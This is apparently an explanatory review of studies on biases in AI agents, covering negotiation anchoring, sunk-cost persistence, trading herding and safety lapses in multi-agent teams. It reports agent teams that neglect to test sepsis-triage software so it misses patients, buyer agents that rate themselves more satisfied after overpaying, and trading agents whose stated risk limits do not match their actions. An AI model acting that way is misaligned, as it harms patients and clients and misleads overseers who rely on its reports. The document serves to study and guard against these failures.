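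These losses indicate how far an error could spread when one agent passes its work to another. Suppose a biasing detail raises the chance that the first agent passes on a wrong answer from 10% to 20%. If the second agent loses 43.5 points of accuracy when given a wrong answer, as Luna did, the detail lowers final accuracy by about 4.4 points. With Claude Opus 5 as the second agent, the detail would have almost no effect on final accuracy.

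### Persistence with a failing plan

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with a plan because of what one has already invested in it. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Eight of the models were less likely to change their approach after this record than after a neutral one of the same length. The rate of changing approach fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, from 87% of runs to 23.5%.

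Describing the failed work in the prompt as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. In the classic experiments on people, participants persisted more when they were personally responsible for the first decision. The agents may therefore have continued because they were following the direction set in the record, rather than trying to justify past effort.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model chose a company division to invest in, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20 million between that division and a second one. It gave its original choice an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones, so it did not persist with a failing choice when deciding alone.

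Pairs of agents reportedly persisted in 46% of runs when one had authority over the other and in 99% when they were equals. These figures need replication because the reported averages are inconsistent. One division's average share of the money was 0.46 for the unequal pairs and 0.99 for the equal pairs, but 0.49 overall, which is impossible because the two groups were almost the same size.

In another test, o4-mini played an executive whose reputation and stock options depended on a failing division, and it gave that division 69% of the money. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because the executive had a personal reason to favour the division.

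A fixed stopping rule may work better than letting the agent decide when to stop searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless search results but rarely stopped because of them, even when told to. It recommends that the surrounding software count the useless results and enforce a stop.

### Opening offers between bargaining agents

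Some companies already let agents negotiate. Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

A high opening offer can lead a buyer's agent to pay much more. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents bargain over 161 items from online listings. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. The buyer paid more with all four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The increase, converted from the study's scores, was 26% to 44% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices.

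In one negotiation, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. When the seller opened at $2,550, they agreed on $2,150. When the seller opened at $2,750, they agreed on $2,450, so raising the opening offer by $200 raised the final price by $300.

Some of this response may be reasonable, because a high opening offer can be evidence of what the seller will accept. Sellers told to use the tactic may also have bargained harder throughout. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer, so having the buyer open may be a simple defence.

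Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the loss in the four main models but did not eliminate it. The reasoning model QwQ lost nothing on average when warned. Anyone relying on the agents' own ratings would have missed the problem, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers rated themselves slightly more satisfied after paying more.

In 9,840 negotiations between agents, Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. Software could calculate the profit and reject such contracts, but this would not stop a buyer from overpaying for an apartment it could still afford.

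### Trading agents

Model traders, like human investors, tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a habit called the disposition effect. In the simulated markets of Ouyang and Sui, agents were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid, even after the analysis accounted for their forecasts. This is consistent with loss aversion (a reluctance to accept losses), although the test did not measure that directly. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model trader's loss aversion depends on context, such as whether the price has just reached a record low.

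Instructing models to suppress such biases made price bubbles smaller, and instructing them to amplify the biases made bubbles larger. However, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that models generally kept prices near the fundamental value and so avoided large bubbles, and that their strategies varied less than people's.

Evidence suggests that language models are less prone than financial professionals to herding, or following the crowd against one's own information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The paper adds that no experiment has tested whether herding increases when markets are under stress.

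Copies of one model can act alike without imitating each other, because they respond similarly to the same data. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency using the same Qwen3 model. In one hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. The record is not enough to tell whether the agents imitated each other or reacted similarly to the same data, but either could raise the price their own clients paid.

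The display can also influence many agents at once. In a later system that mostly used simulated money, the software showed agents a list of the three assets with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.06).

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Adding agents does not guarantee that one will catch an error. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others share the task. Either one Claude agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

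The software was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's safety on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its safety on another.

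Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome and might have labelled neglect more readily after bad results, although it had to quote evidence from the agents' transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

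The interventions provide stronger evidence. The most reliable intervention made one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the single agent's level with every model. A safety lead without the specification helped less consistently. Group chats were unreliable, and so was peer review among agents, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety.

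Catching more sepsis cases also cost more money, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between detection and cost as the right one. A hospital might prefer a different balance, but it would probably want to know that changing the number of agents had changed the balance.

### Blaming the wrong agent

People who see only the final result may correct the wrong agent. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defence. The advisors were not language models. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how many aircraft to send to each side, and the final score reflected all these decisions.

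The timing of the defence affected the score most, and sending aircraft late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early kept their defence and delayed their attack in the next game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong part of their plan. The study was small, and it inferred blame from behaviour, so it's possible that some players were holding aircraft in reserve. A manager who sees only the monthly losses of several agents would have a similar problem working out what to blame, and would not have made any of the decisions.

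### Testing, replay and fixed rules

The best argument for decision agents is that a company can test them far more thoroughly than it can test its staff. It can have an agent decide two versions of a claim, differing in one detail, thousands of times each, whereas a person who has already decided a claim cannot judge it afresh. With 10,000 answers per version, a shift in the approval rate from 60% to 63% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the company could be confident that chance did not explain it.

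Reducing the bias can then prevent more changed decisions than review reverses. In the example of 100,000 claims, a change to the form that halved the 3-point shift would leave 1,500 changed decisions, compared with 2,000 if staff reversed a third of them. The fix would reach every copy of the agent at once, but so would a faulty update.

Researchers can use logs to replay real decisions. Barton and colleagues gave three models 416 recorded market situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the models had to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between identical runs in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Live profits would not have revealed this inconsistency. But a replay keeps the market fixed, so it cannot show how other traders would respond.

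An agent's written reasoning is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule. Some trading agents stated how far the price could move before they would lose their position, yet they took positions of the same size as agents that did not state this, and lost them more often (5.8% against 1.2%). One agent kept citing a strategy that its user had deleted three weeks earlier. A fixed rule that closed positions after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by an estimated 0.39 percentage points, but trading remained unprofitable.

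Testing also reveals only the biases that testers look for. A company that uses the decision model Jev, for example, would have to check the model's probabilities as well as its choices if other software acts on them. Sellers who try to steer shopping agents have good reason to search for details that a company's tests leave out.
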